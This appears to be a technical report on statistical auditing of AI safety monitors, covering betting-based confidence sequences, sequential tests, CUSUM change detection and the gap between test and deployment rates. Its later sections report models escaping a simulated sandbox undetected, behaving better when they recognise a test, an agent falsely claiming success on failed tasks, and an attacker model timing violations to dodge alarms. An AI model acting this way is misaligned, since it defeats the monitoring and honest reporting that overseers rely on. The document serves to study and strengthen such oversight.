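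Even so, the method is useless for a false-alarm rate near 0.5%, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin wide enough for a rate of 50%, where results vary most. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no result is 0.5 at a rate of 50%, but about 0.07 at a rate of 0.5%.

### Betting against a hypothesis

Treating the test as a bet gives narrower confidence sequences. A gambler who suspects that the false-alarm rate is 1% starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at most 0.5%. After each harmless transcript, the stake is multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability at 1% to its probability at 0.5%. A false alarm therefore doubles the stake (0.01/0.005), and a correct pass multiplies it by about 0.995 (0.99/0.995).

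If the true rate is 0.5%, the expected multiplier is 0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99/0.995) = 1, so the game is fair. If the true rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, no stopping rule can raise the expected stake above 1. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to define an e-process, a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

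By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If a gambler who stops at 20 had more than a 1/20 chance of getting there, the expected stake would be more than 1/20 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The operator can therefore check the stake after every transcript and reject the hypothesis once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis.

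If the true rate is 1%, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.00194 per transcript. Dividing ln 20 by this growth rate gives an estimate of about 1,540 harmless transcripts for the stake to reach 20. The actual average is about 1,670, because the last doubling usually takes the stake past 20. At a true rate of 2%, the actual average is about 370.

This takes little human work in live traffic, because nearly all unflagged transcripts are harmless and the analyst can count them as correct passes without reading them. Reviewers only have to check the flags, about 17 on average if the rate is 1%.

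The same method works for the detection rate, with seeded test cases in place of harmless transcripts. Suppose an operator wants to test the claim that a monitor detects at least 80% of violations, but suspects that it detects only 60%. The operator doubles the stake after each miss and multiplies it by 0.75 after each detection. If the rate is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 30 test cases on average.

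The game is fair only if earlier results don't help predict the next one. If legitimate security work arrives in bursts, one false alarm makes another more likely, and the stake can reach 20 too often even when the average rate is within the limit. Analysing transcripts from a fixed batch in random order avoids this problem. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a version for sampling without replacement, which suits a random audit of one month's transcripts.

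The same method can run inside a single transcript. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a framework called E-valuator, which scores an agent's work after each step. For each score, it calculates the ratio of the score's probability in failed runs to its probability in successful runs, and it raises an alarm when the product of these ratios reaches 1/α. If these probabilities are correct, a successful run has at most an α chance of ever triggering an alarm. The 1/α threshold is conservative. A threshold estimated from calibration data detects more failures, but its guarantee may not hold for every calibration set.

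### Wald's sequential test

The gambler's stake is the likelihood ratio from the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test adds a lower limit, so it can also end in favour of the original hypothesis. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the operator concludes that the rate is 1% if the ratio reaches 19 or 0.5% if the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise keeps sampling.

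In the example, the sequential test needs about 1,500 cases on average if the rate is 1% and 1,750 if it is 0.5%. A fixed-size test with similar error rates needs about 3,300, though some sequential tests run longer than that.

According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the test for quality assurance during the Second World War. With both limits, the test ends with probability 1 even if the truth lies between the two hypotheses, so the paper is too pessimistic when it says the test must then continue forever. In the example, the test takes longest when the true rate is near 0.72%, averaging about 2,700 cases.

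The gambler's version, which has no lower limit, does have this problem. The stake grows in the long run only if the true rate is above 0.72%. At a true rate of 0.6%, the monitor exceeds the 0.5% limit, but the stake shrinks towards zero and the operator will probably never find out.

### Mixtures of bets

An operator who wants to certify that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5% bets against the hypothesis that it is 0.5% or more. The boldest bet is that the monitor never raises a false alarm. Each correct pass then multiplies the stake by 1/0.995, and the stake reaches 20 after 598 clean cases. The fixed-sample bound requires the same number, so continuous checking needs no extra cases here. But a single false alarm permanently reduces the stake to zero.

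A safer gambler puts half the stake on a rate of zero and half on a rate of 0.1%. The total reaches 20 after 653 clean cases. If one false alarm occurs, the gambler loses the first half, but the second can still bring the total to 20 after about 1,320 cases. A fixed-sample test that allowed one false alarm from the start would need about 950 cases.

In the method of mixtures, the gambler can spread the stake over any number of alternatives, or over a continuous range of them. An average of fair games is also fair, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total.

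Waudby-Smith and Ramdas turn bets into a confidence sequence by playing a separate game against every candidate rate. At any moment, the interval consists of the rates against which the stake has not yet reached 20. The gambler can base the size of each bet on earlier results, as long as the bet is fixed before the next result arrives.

If the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, the calculation is short. After x false alarms in n cases, the 95% interval contains every rate p for which

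(n + 1) × (the binomial probability of exactly x false alarms at rate p) > 0.05.

For 5 false alarms in 1,000 cases, the mixture interval runs from 0.04% to 2.0%, while the simple sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality runs from 0% to 10%. For 50 in 10,000, the ranges are 0.25% to 0.87% and 0% to 3.9%, respectively. The mixture intervals are about twice as wide as exact intervals for a single look. Similarly, Howard and colleagues found that the widths of intervals from one of their mixtures stayed within a factor of two of those of ordinary intervals as the sample size varied over five orders of magnitude.

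An even spread is inefficient when events are very rare, because it puts 99% of the stake on rates above 1%. Certifying a rate below 0.5% would then take about 2,130 clean cases. The operator can reduce that number by concentrating the stake on plausible rates. Howard and colleagues also stress choosing the sample size at which the interval should be narrowest, since narrowing it there widens it at other sample sizes.

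In Asiaee's experiments, which test explanations of how neural networks work, the half-width after 2,000 trials was about 7 points for the Hoeffding sequence and 0.5 points for a betting sequence. In one test on a small language model, certifying a score of at least 0.90 took 1,875 trials with the Hoeffding sequence and 102 with betting. Betting helps most when scores vary little from trial to trial, as these did.

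### Planned looks

Confidence sequences stay valid however many times an operator checks the data. An operator who knows the number of checks in advance can get narrower intervals by allowing for only that many. Clinical trials do this with group-sequential designs, in which investigators analyse the data after each planned group of patients.

Pocock calculated a stricter significance level that investigators can use at every look. For five looks, a level of 1.58% keeps the overall error at 5% and makes each interval about 23% wider than an ordinary one. For ten looks, the level is 1.06% and the intervals are 30% wider. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had obtained nearly the same level for ten looks, 1.07%, four years earlier. McPherson also insisted that investigators specify the number and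 timing of looks in the trial's protocol.

Early looks deserve more caution. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a treatment that has no effect. About 40% of the way through, adding one patient to each group made the difference statistically significant (p = 0.042), but by the end it was no longer significant (p = 0.212). The O'Brien-Fleming design therefore sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it as data accumulate. With five looks, the first requires a difference of about 4.6 standard errors, while the last uses a significance level of about 4%, close to the usual 5%.

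Alpha-spending functions allow more flexible timing of the checks. Investigators decide beforehand how much of the 5% allowance they can use by the time they have collected a given fraction of the planned data. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that used this method and stopped after 174 of its 690 planned patients had completed follow-up, because the treatment was clearly working.

Pocock's levels rely on a normal approximation, which is unreliable for rare events. An operator can instead calculate exact intervals and split the 5% allowance across the looks. With 1% for each of five looks, 5 false alarms in 1,000 cases give an interval of 0.11% to 1.41%. This interval is 30% wider than the interval for a single look, whereas the mixture interval is about 100% wider.

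A group-sequential design's guarantee ends with the last planned look, so the design suits a test with a fixed budget, such as checking a new monitor on 1,000 seeded cases before launch. A confidence sequence suits a deployment with no end date.

### The dispute over stopping rules

Suppose two analysts each find 5 false alarms in 1,000 harmless transcripts. One planned to examine exactly 1,000, while the other checked the results every day and would have stopped earlier if they had been bad. Statisticians disagree about whether the two have the same evidence.

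Many Bayesians say that the two analysts should draw the same conclusions if they start with the same prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior depends only on the prior and on the probability of the data at each possible rate p, which is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁹⁹⁵ for both analysts. An analyst's unused plan to stop earlier has no effect on the monitor, so it shouldn't affect conclusions about the monitor. In the AISI paper *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) uses this argument, known as the stopping rule principle, to justify ending tests of language models early.

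Frequentists reply that the plan affects how often the method misleads people. An analyst who keeps collecting data until a 95% interval excludes 0.5% will eventually succeed, even if the true rate is 0.5%. Using a Bayesian interval doesn't prevent this, because with a smooth prior and plenty of data it is almost identical to an ordinary one.

Both arguments are correct, but they concern different guarantees. The Bayesian guarantee is an average over monitors. If the prior matches how common each false-alarm rate is among them, 95% of reported intervals will contain the true rate, whatever the stopping rule. But the intervals can still miss often for monitors with one particular rate, such as those exactly at the limit, and the Bayesian guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. The frequentist guarantee applies to every possible rate and needs no prior, but the analyst has to account for every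 check of the data.

If the analyst uses the same distribution for the confidence sequence's mixture and the Bayesian prior, the stake against a rate equals the rate's prior density divided by its posterior density. The confidence sequence therefore excludes a rate only when its posterior density is at most a twentieth of its prior density. A 95% Bayesian interval excludes more rates, because it leaves out the outer 5% of the posterior.

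| Method | 95% interval for 5 false alarms in 1,000 | What an auditor can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval, one look | 0.16% to 1.16% | At least a 95% chance of being right, at one sample size fixed in advance |
| Exact intervals, five planned looks | 0.11% to 1.41% | At least a 95% chance that all five are right |
| Mixture confidence sequence | 0.04% to 2.0% | At least a 95% chance that every interval is right, with no limit on looks |
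| Bayesian interval, uniform prior | 0.22% to 1.16% | A 95% probability given the prior, under any stopping rule |

An outside auditor often can't tell how many times a developer checked the results before reporting them. A confidence sequence is then the safest choice, because its guarantee holds regardless of the number of checks. Drug regulators take a similar view of Bayesian trials. *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* treats control of the overall false-positive rate, across all checks, as the primary concern in designing them.

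### Savings in tests of language models

Pilditch's method stops testing when a Bayesian interval is narrow enough or has stopped narrowing. Pilditch ran nine evaluations in full, most with 200 questions asked ten times each, and recorded when the method would have stopped. Stopping then would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. The shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The savings would be smaller in a test that asked each question fewer times.

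These results show that the shortened runs gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, but not that the intervals were reliable. In a separate simulation, the model's nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch notes that the method guarantees the width of an interval, not its coverage. This may be acceptable for comparing models, but an auditor who needs to certify a limit should use a method with guaranteed coverage.

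The method is also poorly suited to very low rates at the settings Pilditch used. It normally stops when the interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. For estimated rates below 1%, the interval must be narrower than 1 point, but that limit is still twice the false-alarm rate in the running example. None of the nine evaluations had a score low enough to trigger this stricter rule, although Pilditch tested it separately.

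How much testing can be saved also depends on how close the result is to the decision threshold. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, warns that comparing two similar models may take almost the full benchmark. Similarly, checking a monitor whose rate is close to the operator's limit may take almost the full planned sample.

E-processes also let auditors choose each test case based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues used this flexibility to search for groups of inputs on which an AI system performs badly. In simulations, an auditor who already knew the weak group could prove the failure with as few as 15 to 25 cases. They also tested a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate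 on the weak categories.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. In the simulations, auditors with less effective search strategies often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass rules out a weak group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any such group that exists.

Choosing cases adaptively doesn't always save work. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to select informative benchmark questions for a new model. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random narrowed the confidence sequence faster. One reason is that when some questions are very unlikely to be selected, the gambler must bet less to keep the stake from becoming negative, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

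## Detecting that a rate has changed

A confidence sequence for a monitor's false-alarm rate assumes a single rate. But the rate can jump when a developer updates the model or the monitor, or when customers bring a new kind of task. Such a jump barely changes the average over all past data. Suppose a monitor's false-alarm rate is 0.5% for a year and then doubles to 1%. After a month at the new rate, the average since launch is only 0.54%.

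The gambler's stake in the sequential test has the same problem. While the rate is 0.5%, the logarithm of the stake falls by an average of about 0.0015 per transcript, reaching about −1,550 after a month. Once the rate doubles, the logarithm rises by an average of about 0.0019 per transcript, so it takes about 800,000 transcripts just to bring the stake back to 1.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple solution, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. The analyst keeps a running score W, which starts at zero and changes with each new result:

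Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ).

Here ℓₙ is the logarithm of the ratio of the result's probability after the suspected change to its probability before. If the false-alarm rate changes from 0.5% to 1%, a false alarm adds ln 2, or 0.693, and a correct pass subtracts about 0.005. The analyst declares a change when W reaches a threshold b.

W is the logarithm of a gambler's stake, which is reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Evidence against a change therefore can't accumulate over a long quiet period and delay a later alarm. But each reset gives the gambler free money, which makes the game unfair, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Analysts measure how often this happens by the mean time to a false alarm.

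Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but a real change then takes longer to detect. The table gives approximate figures for the running example, which has about 1,400 transcripts an hour.

| Mean time to a false alarm | Threshold b | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.1 | 3,300 transcripts (2.4 hours) |
| One year | 9.6 | 4,500 transcripts (3.3 hours) |
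| Ten years | 11.9 | 5,700 transcripts (4.1 hours) |

Making false alarms ten times rarer costs only about 1,200 more transcripts of delay.

The delay also depends on when the change happens and on the data just before it. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that finding a rule with the shortest delay for every change time is generally intractable. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, instead proposed judging rules by their worst case, the longest average delay over all change times and all preceding data. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that begins when W is zero, and the table gives the delays for it. Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to optimal by this criterion when false alarms are very rare, and later researchers proved that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

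The theory also gives the delay as the logarithm of the mean time to a false alarm, divided by the average gain in W per observation after the change. For one false alarm a year, or one per 12 million transcripts, this is 16.3 ÷ 0.00194, or about 8,400 transcripts. The formula ignores constants that matter at this scale, so it gives nearly twice the delay in the table.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent and that the rate before the change was 0.5%. They also depend on the size of the change. With the threshold of 9.6, a rise to only 0.6% would take about 350,000 transcripts to detect, or more than ten days. If 0.6% were the monitor's normal rate, the CUSUM would falsely signal a change about once every 350,000 transcripts.

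### Has the monitor got worse, or are there fewer violations?

Suppose confirmed detections fall from 80 one month to 40 the next. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it has two very different explanations.

| | Violations | Detection rate | Confirmed detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 80% | 80 | 5,000 |
| The monitor has got worse | 100 | 40% | 40 | 5,000 |
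| There are fewer violations | 50 | 80% | 40 | 5,000 |

The last two rows have the same numbers of flags and confirmed detections, so no analysis of those counts can distinguish them. The total number of flags doesn't show the drop, because that total varies by about 70 from month to month by chance.

Seeded test cases separate the two explanations because the operator knows how many there are. If the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, a miss is three times as likely as before and a detection is half as likely. Each case then adds an average of 0.6 × ln 3 − 0.4 × ln 2, or 0.38, to the log evidence for the decline. Dividing ln 20 by 0.38 gives about eight cases to reach 20-to-1 evidence at that average rate. A test that stops when it reaches 20 to 1 takes about nine on average, because the last case usually pushes the evidence past that ratio. If the detection rate is still 80%, reaching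 20-to-1 evidence for 80% over 40% takes about ten cases. Smaller declines take more cases.

The operator could also run a CUSUM on one seeded case a day. With a threshold of 8.2, the mean time to a false alarm is at least ten years, and a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% triggers an alarm within 25 days on average. If confirmed detections halve, the operator would do better to run ten extra seeded cases the same day than to wait that long. All of this assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch seeded cases as real violations.

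Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used fixed test cases to solve a similar problem. When an AI judge scores a product and the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. Li had the current judge repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labelled items. Changes in the product can't affect these scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. Li set one alarm on the product's scores and another on the scores for the fixed items. If the second went off before the first, or within a set number of items after it, Li attributed the change to the judge.

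In one experiment, Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which made the product look worse. With 200 fixed items and one rescoring for every five product items, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The rule was usually wrong when testing was too slow. In another 60 runs, only the judge changed, through a simulated shift in its scores. With 50 fixed items and one rescoring for every 20 product items, the rule identified the product as the cause in 48 of these runs, because the product alarm went off long before the fixed items provided enough evidence. Li also repeated an ordinary significance test on a rolling window after every new score. This test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

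A fixed set of test cases can show that a monitor has changed, but the detection rate can also fall because the violations have changed. If users find a new way to evade the monitor, it will still catch all the old test cases. The operator therefore needs new seeded cases as well as the fixed set.

Banks face a related question when borrowers repay mortgages early. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) separates a change in the number of early repayments from a change in how well a model's scores predict which loans they will be. The method takes each month's number as given and calculates the probability that those particular loans would be the ones repaid. In data on American mortgages from 2016 to 2025, an alarm for the overall level went off for both models tested, but an alarm for predictive strength below a set limit went off for neither. A separate test did find changes in predictive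 strength. The method assumes a logistic relationship between scores and outcomes, and it requires the outcome of every loan. An operator who reviews only flagged transcripts doesn't have the outcome of every transcript.

### Labels that arrive late

A review backlog can also make confirmed detections fall from 80 to 40, even if the monitor and the violations have not changed, because reviewers may have finished only half of this month's cases when the analyst counts them. The analyst should allow the same review time for each month's transcripts, for example by counting only the violations confirmed within 14 days of each transcript.

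Late labels can also make it look as if the rate has changed when it hasn't. Suppose the analyst in the running example counts unflagged transcripts as correct passes immediately but adds false alarms only once reviewers confirm them. The passes push W down to zero during the wait. When the reviewers then clear a backlog, 14 confirmed false alarms in a row take W past 9.6, even if the rate is still 0.5%. To avoid this, the analyst can process transcripts in their original order and pause at each flag that has no verdict yet.

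The alarm then cannot come before the verdicts. If reviewers take a week, the three hours that CUSUM needs hardly matter, and faster reviews would help far more than a better statistical method. For the false-alarm rate, the operator can avoid the wait by running the CUSUM on unreviewed flags, since more than 98% of them are false alarms. Reviewers can then check whether a surge in flags comes from harmless transcripts or real violations. Seeded cases avoid the delay because the operator knows the right answer in advance.

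*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) proves that a betting alarm stays valid if it processes labels in the order they arrive. The proof assumes that the system keeps the same configuration, its errors are independent, the delays do not depend on the outcomes, and the analyst fixes each bet before the next batch of labels arrives. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, the false-alarm probability was about 2%, within the 5% limit. The assumption about delays fails if reviewers dismiss obvious false positives in minutes but take weeks over possible violations, because the first verdicts to arrive are then mostly dismissals.

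### Alarms against behaviour that adapts

An attacker who knows which alternative an alarm is tuned to can stay at a rate that the alarm is slow to detect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* compares such an alarm with one based on a mixture of bets.

The experiment used 48 sets of matched deployments. Each deployment gave an AI agent up to 24 simulated banking tasks. Before each task, a second language model decided whether to try to make the agent commit a violation, and about half of its attempts succeeded. This attacker could see the outcomes of earlier tasks, the exact alarm rule and the current evidence against it. Both alarms tested whether the violation rate was above 5%. In one, the bet was on a rate of 50%, while in the other, the stake was spread evenly over 24 rates between 5% and 100%. An alarm ended the deployment.

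| | Deployments stopped | Tasks run, on average | Violations, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 12.00 |
| Alarm tuned to 50% | 38 of 48 | 16.69 | 4.71 |
| Mixture alarm | 45 of 48 | 12.21 | 3.81 |
| No attacks | 0 of 48 | 24.00 | 0 |

The mixture alarm allowed 0.90 fewer violations per deployment than the tuned alarm (95% interval 0.42 to 1.35) because it stopped deployments sooner. Its violation rate per task run was slightly higher, at 31% compared with 28%. An operator who loses a lot of useful work when a deployment stops might therefore prefer the tuned alarm.

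The mixture alarm's advantage is clearer in longer deployments. The tuned alarm's evidence grows on average only if the violation rate is above 21.8%. An attacker who causes violations in a steady 15% of tasks has a better than even chance of never triggering it. Over 10,000 tasks, this attacker would cause about 1,000 more violations than a 5% rate would produce. By the paper's formula, the mixture alarm limits this excess to about 290, whatever the attacker does.

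The guarantee assumes that the operator learns the true outcome of every task before the next one starts, which is rarely possible when most transcripts go unread. The limit on false alarms also assumes that the violation rate without an attacker is at most 5%. The deployments without attacks had no violations, so they were an easy test of that limit. Stopping after an alarm can't undo harm that has already occurred.

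### Alarms that stay valid through updates

Starting a new 5% test after every update lets false alarms accumulate, just as repeated checking does. Dubey and Huo instead run one test across all updates. They applied this method to a system that answers each question with a set of possible answers, where an error is a set that omits the correct answer.

Each new version of the system gets an allowance, which is an upper confidence bound on its error rate. The gambler bets that errors exceed the current allowance, and the stake carries over from one version to the next. The operator has to follow three rules:

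- Choose the new version before drawing the labelled data used to calculate its allowance.
- Divide a single error budget among all attempts to calculate an allowance, including discarded ones.
- Fix the version, its allowance and the size of the bet before each question arrives.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the sum of two parts, one for the bets and one for allowances that are too low by chance. An alarm is false if no version's error rate has risen above its allowance. The bound holds for any number of updates, even if the operator chooses them in response to earlier results. In a simulation with 100 updates, the probability of a false alarm or a wrong allowance was 4.9% when all updates shared a 10% budget and 99% when each had its own 5% budget.

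Dubey and Huo also replayed a language model's stored answers to multiple-choice questions, switching to a different subject after 500 questions. With a total error budget of 5%, the alarm went off in all 210 runs where the switch was harmful and in none of the 222 where it was harmless or didn't happen. Many runs used the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than 432 independent tests would be.

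The guarantee makes the alarm less sensitive. With 100 labelled questions and a target error rate of 10%, the allowance in one experiment was 17.5%, and the alarm is designed not to respond to any increase up to that level. CUSUM can also be better at finding small changes. When errors rose from 10% to 12.3% in simulated data, a CUSUM given the new rate in advance detected the change within 5,000 questions in more than 90% of runs, compared with 60% for a basic version of Dubey and Huo's alarm. But over 20,000 questions with the same thresholds, CUSUM and a similar method raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the basic alarm.

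Carrying the stake over also brings back the problem of long quiet periods. Dubey and Huo's default alarm therefore mixes bets that start at different times, so part of the stake is always on a recently started bet. After 50,000 questions without a problem, the alarm still detected 99.8% of harmful changes.

An operator could use the same rules when updating a monitor. The operator could set the allowance for the monitor's miss rate at an exact upper bound from new seeded cases, and the gambler would bet on later ones. The later cases must be comparable to those used for the allowance, because harder cases could trigger the alarm even if the monitor hadn't changed.

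### Comparing an old and a new version

Before replacing a model, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same inputs. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that inputs on which both versions give the same answer contribute nothing to the difference in their error rates. If the versions disagree on 0.3% of inputs, this shows without any labeling that their error rates differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. If they disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements and use inverse-probability weighting and a confidence sequence to bound the difference.

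Balachandran tested this on 785 pairs of models, mostly small classifiers. In 56% of audits, no labels were needed to certify that an acceptable update raised the error rate by less than one percentage point. Where disagreement was too common for that, audits needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled regardless of disagreement. The method also detected 651 of 660 updates that raised the error rate by at least two points, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

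The idea also works for monitors, but not if overall error is the measure. In the running example, a new monitor that flagged nothing would disagree with the old one on only 0.5% of transcripts. The operator could therefore certify it at a tolerance of one percentage point without reading any transcripts, even though it would miss every violation. Its overall error rate would even be lower than the old monitor's, because it would raise no false alarms.

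The operator should instead count violations among the transcripts that only one monitor flagged. Suppose the old monitor flags 5,080 transcripts and the new one flags 4,600, with 4,000 flagged by both. Reviewers read the 1,080 that only the old monitor flagged and find three violations, then read the 600 that only the new one flagged and find nine. If the old monitor caught 80 violations in total, the new one caught 86 (80 − 3 + 9), so its detection rate that month was 7.5% higher in relative terms. The operator can make this comparison without knowing how many violations both monitors missed, but would need that number to calculate either detection rate.

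Balachandran's guarantee holds only if the choice of which disagreements to label doesn't depend on the outcome, so they can't be chosen because of customer complaints. The method also assumes that an error depends only on the model's answer and the correct label, and that the mix of traffic stays the same. When Balachandran changed the mix during the test, nominal 95% confidence sequences missed the running average difference in 6.4% of runs with gradual changes and 15.9% of runs with sudden bursts. Restarting the sequence every 2,000 inputs reduced the failure rate per window to 0.01% for gradual changes and 6.5% for sudden bursts.

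## Whether rates measured in tests hold in deployment

A monitor that flags 45 of 50 test violations has an exact 95% interval of 78% to 97% for its detection rate. The interval allows for sampling error only: another 50 cases of the same kind might have given a different count. It makes no allowance for differences between the test and live traffic. An operator who wants to use 78% as a lower bound for the deployment also has to accept four premises:

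- The test violations resemble real ones.
- The monitored system and the work people give it are the same as in the test.
- The system can't tell a test from ordinary work.
- The system and its users don't change their behaviour in response to the monitor.

More test cases don't make any of these assumptions more likely to be true. If the monitor flagged 450 of 500 test violations, the interval would narrow to 87–92%. But if it catches only 60% of violations in deployment, the narrower interval is further from that rate than the wider one.

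### Whether test violations resemble real ones

The choice of test cases can matter far more than their number. Griffin, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to over 20%, depending on how they produced the test cases.

Suppose two teams each test a monitor on 1,000 cases, and one team counts 5 misses while the other counts 200. The exact 95% intervals for the miss rate are 0.2% to 1.2% and 17.6% to 22.6%. Both intervals can be correct for the kind of case each team tested, but the teams can't tell from these statistics which kind is closer to real violations.

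Griffin and colleagues conclude that using a measured miss rate as evidence about deployment requires a separate argument, which they call a legitimacy argument. They want to forecast the probability that the monitor fails to flag the transcript containing the system's first dangerous action. No such transcript exists before deployment, so testers use substitutes that the system might never produce in normal work. The substitutes come from safe test environments, and each records a harmful task that someone specified in advance, whereas a real violation may be something nobody thought to specify. They can also contain clues that they come from a test, such as references to it.

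If different sets of test cases gave very different miss rates, a developer who claims the lowest has to explain why the harder cases are a worse guide to deployment. If the rates were similar, the developer still has to explain why an untried kind of case would not have given a different miss rate. For several weeks, Griffin and colleagues had limited success finding harder cases. If they had stopped then, they might have concluded that the monitor was robust.

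The study covered one monitor on a few dozen tasks, so the range could be narrower or wider elsewhere. An argument is needed however wide the range is. The paper describes making such arguments convincing as an open problem.

### When the system or its use changes

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measures how one monitor's rates vary with the work it checks. The monitor is meant to detect ordinary failure, not misconduct. The monitored agent operates a desktop computer by reading screenshots and using the mouse and keyboard. It attempted 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark for such agents, and failed 71. It reported success at the end of 64 of those failed runs, so its own reports were a poor way to detect failure.

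CURA scores each step of a run on six signals, including the amount of text the agent writes, phrases such as "not working" in its reasoning, and how far the next screen differs from what a successful run would show. A CUSUM adds up the scores and raises an alarm at a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs. They started with a very high threshold and tested lower ones in turn, keeping the last one for which an exact binomial test showed a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

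The alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42%) at a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Half of these alarms came at least 31 steps before the run ended. Kumar and colleagues also checked the guarantee, which is that the false-alarm rate stays within 10% with 95% confidence, by splitting the successful runs at random 200 times. The rate on unseen runs exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the splits, just under the 5% that the guarantee allows.

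That guarantee covers false alarms only. Detection varied widely between kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Several applications at once | 61% |
| Web browser | 22% |
| Media player | 0% |
| Documents | 0% |

The alarm responds to long, unproductive runs, but most of the failures it missed ended quickly, with a confident but wrong claim of success. Tasks with several applications accounted for 28 of the 71 failures, and without them the detection rate would have been 30%. The two detection rates of zero are imprecise, because the nine other kinds of task had fewer than five failures each on average. An alarm that misses all five of five failures could still have a true detection rate of up to 45%.

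The average of 42% therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proves that a change of mix can move such an average by at most the share of cases that move from one kind to another, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If 20% of the failures moved from tasks with several applications to document tasks, detection could fall by 12 points, from 42% to 30%, with no change in the monitor.

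When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one and kept the monitor's old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. From 6.6%, that would be an increase to about 20%, twice the certified limit. In the running example, a tripled rate would produce 15,000 false alarms a month for the same 80 detected violations. Resetting the threshold after each such change corrects this and requires only successful runs from the new system.

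An operator would soon notice a surge in flags, for example with the CUSUM described earlier. A fall in the detection rate is much harder to see, and a new model can lower it by failing in new ways. For example, when Kumar and colleagues tested a smaller, weaker agent on the same tasks, it tended to repeat itself until it ran out of steps, and it declared failure 142 times, which the stronger agent never did.

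Newer models may also be better at avoiding detection. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports an AISI experiment in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This figure reflects skill at both escaping and avoiding the monitor, so it isn't a miss rate. But an operator who relied on tests of the earlier models would have underestimated the risk.

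### When the system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to detect that someone is testing it. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, some models use it to appear safer or less capable than they are. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技.

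There is more evidence that models consider whether they are being tested than that this changes their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a similar effect in other models. Removing their awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour.

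Developers' tests don't settle how much a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 is aware of a test but says little about the effect on its behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

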